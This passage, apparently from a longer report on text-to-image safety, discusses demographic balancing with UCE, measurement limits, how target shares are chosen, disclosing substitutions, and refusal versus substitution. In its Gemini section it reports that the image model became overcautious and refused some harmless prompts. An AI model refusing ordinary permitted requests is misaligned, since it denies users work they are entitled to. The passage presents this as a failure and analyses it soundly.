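A score of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 84 to 16, and 0.22 to about 61 to 39. The team then balanced occupations, removed nudity and erased artists' styles in a single edit. The average imbalance was 0.27, only slightly worse than with balancing alone. On risky prompts, detected nudity fell by 58%, compared with 49% when they removed only nudity and 64% with a version of ESD. So balancing didn't make nudity removal less effective, although 42% of the detected nudity remained.

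These results probably overstate how well the method works, because CLIP was used both to guide the balancing and to measure the outcome. Gandikota and colleagues judged racial diversity only by looking at examples, since they considered automatic classification too error-prone. They also balanced everyday occupations, not the people who appear in response to unsafe requests. EMMA's bias test covered only UCE's erasure, not its balancing. An engineer using UCE for substitution would have to balance the concept that replaces the unsafe one, such as "a person", and then test the result with unsafe requests.

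Balancing the pictures for one phrase also doesn't balance the pictures for longer phrases that contain it. Stable Diffusion showed men in 50% of its pictures of "person" but 88% of its pictures of "successful person". Men made up 48% of the pictures of "a black person" and 96% of the pictures of "a native american person", so a generator that showed more Native American people would also show more men. The list of things to balance has no natural end, and each new item takes more rounds of generating and counting pictures.

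### When Google added diversity where it didn't fit

In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini app's ability to generate pictures of people after the app produced historically inaccurate ones. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained the failure in the company post *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.* Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

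Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for football players may well want a range of people, but someone who asks for a Black teacher, a white veterinarian, or people in a particular cultural or historical setting should get exactly that.

The episode shows the risk of any repair that draws an identity at random when the request names none. "A medieval English king stabbing a rival" contains no ethnic term, but the setting limits who the king can plausibly be. Such a repair therefore needs a step that decides whether a request leaves identity open, and engineers have to test that step on historical and cultural scenes. The step can also wrongly treat identity as fixed, for example by assuming that "a surgeon" means a man.

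### Who should appear

UCE's program takes the desired share of each group as an input, so an engineer has to choose the shares. Gandikota and colleagues chose an even split between women and men. They acknowledged that this leaves out nonbinary people, and worried that editing in visual signs of nonbinary identity would create new stereotypes.

Giving each group an equal share is simple and needs no outside data. Advocates can argue that millions of people shouldn't learn from a generator that doctors are men. But the result depends on which groups are on the list. With FairFace's seven ethnic groups, for example, about 14% of the guests in generated images of a Nigerian wedding would be White.

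Real-world shares avoid that absurdity and suit users who want a realistic picture. But they also reproduce past exclusion in new pictures, and someone has to choose which country and year to use. For unsafe requests, it is also unclear which population the shares should describe. If the request is for a person threatening someone with a knife and the replacement shows a person at a table, the relevant population could be violent offenders or people who sit at tables. Using offenders would mean that crime statistics determine who appears in a picture that contains no crime.

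When a request specifies a person's demographic traits, the user's stated intent should take priority over other goals, including balancing demographics across all outputs. A user who asks for a Nigerian grandmother is not better served by a Norwegian one. This principle doesn't help decide which traits to show when the request leaves them out.

A more modest target for the safety method itself is to keep the stated identity and otherwise leave the demographic mix as it would be after a minimal edit. This makes the safety team responsible for the changes it causes and leaves the generator's defaults to whoever controls the generator. But both teams can meet their targets while the user still sees only white men, so the operator also needs a target for the finished pictures.

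### Telling the user, or refusing

Every repair so far leaves some errors, and users can help catch them if the system discloses what it changed. If a user asks for a picture of a grandmother with a rifle, a notice such as "We removed the rifle from your request" lets the user see that the grandmother should still be there. Showing several alternatives makes a skew easier to notice than showing one. A precise notice also helps people probing for gaps in the filter, though one that names only the removed element reveals little.

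SPOT can show the user its rewritten prompt. SafeR-CLIP has no rewritten prompt to show, and its encoder doesn't record whether it replaced anything. An operator could use a separate classifier to guess when a substitution happened and notify the user, but the notice would sometimes be wrong. This is a good reason to prefer methods that make the substitution at request time, even if they are slower.

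Das and colleagues argue against refusing because a system can't reliably distinguish a malicious user from one who hit the filter by accident, and the second user is better off with a picture that leaves out only the unacceptable part. Their argument depends on the replacement being faithful to the request. When the system can find only a picture of a different person in a different scene, the user gets something they didn't ask for and may not realize it.

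Refusal is then the more honest answer. It is also better when the request portrays a group in a harmful way. If someone asks for a hateful caricature of a Jewish banker, a version that keeps the identity may keep the insult, and a version that drops it erases a Jewish person from the picture. But refusing does the most harm to groups whose harmless requests the filter wrongly flags.
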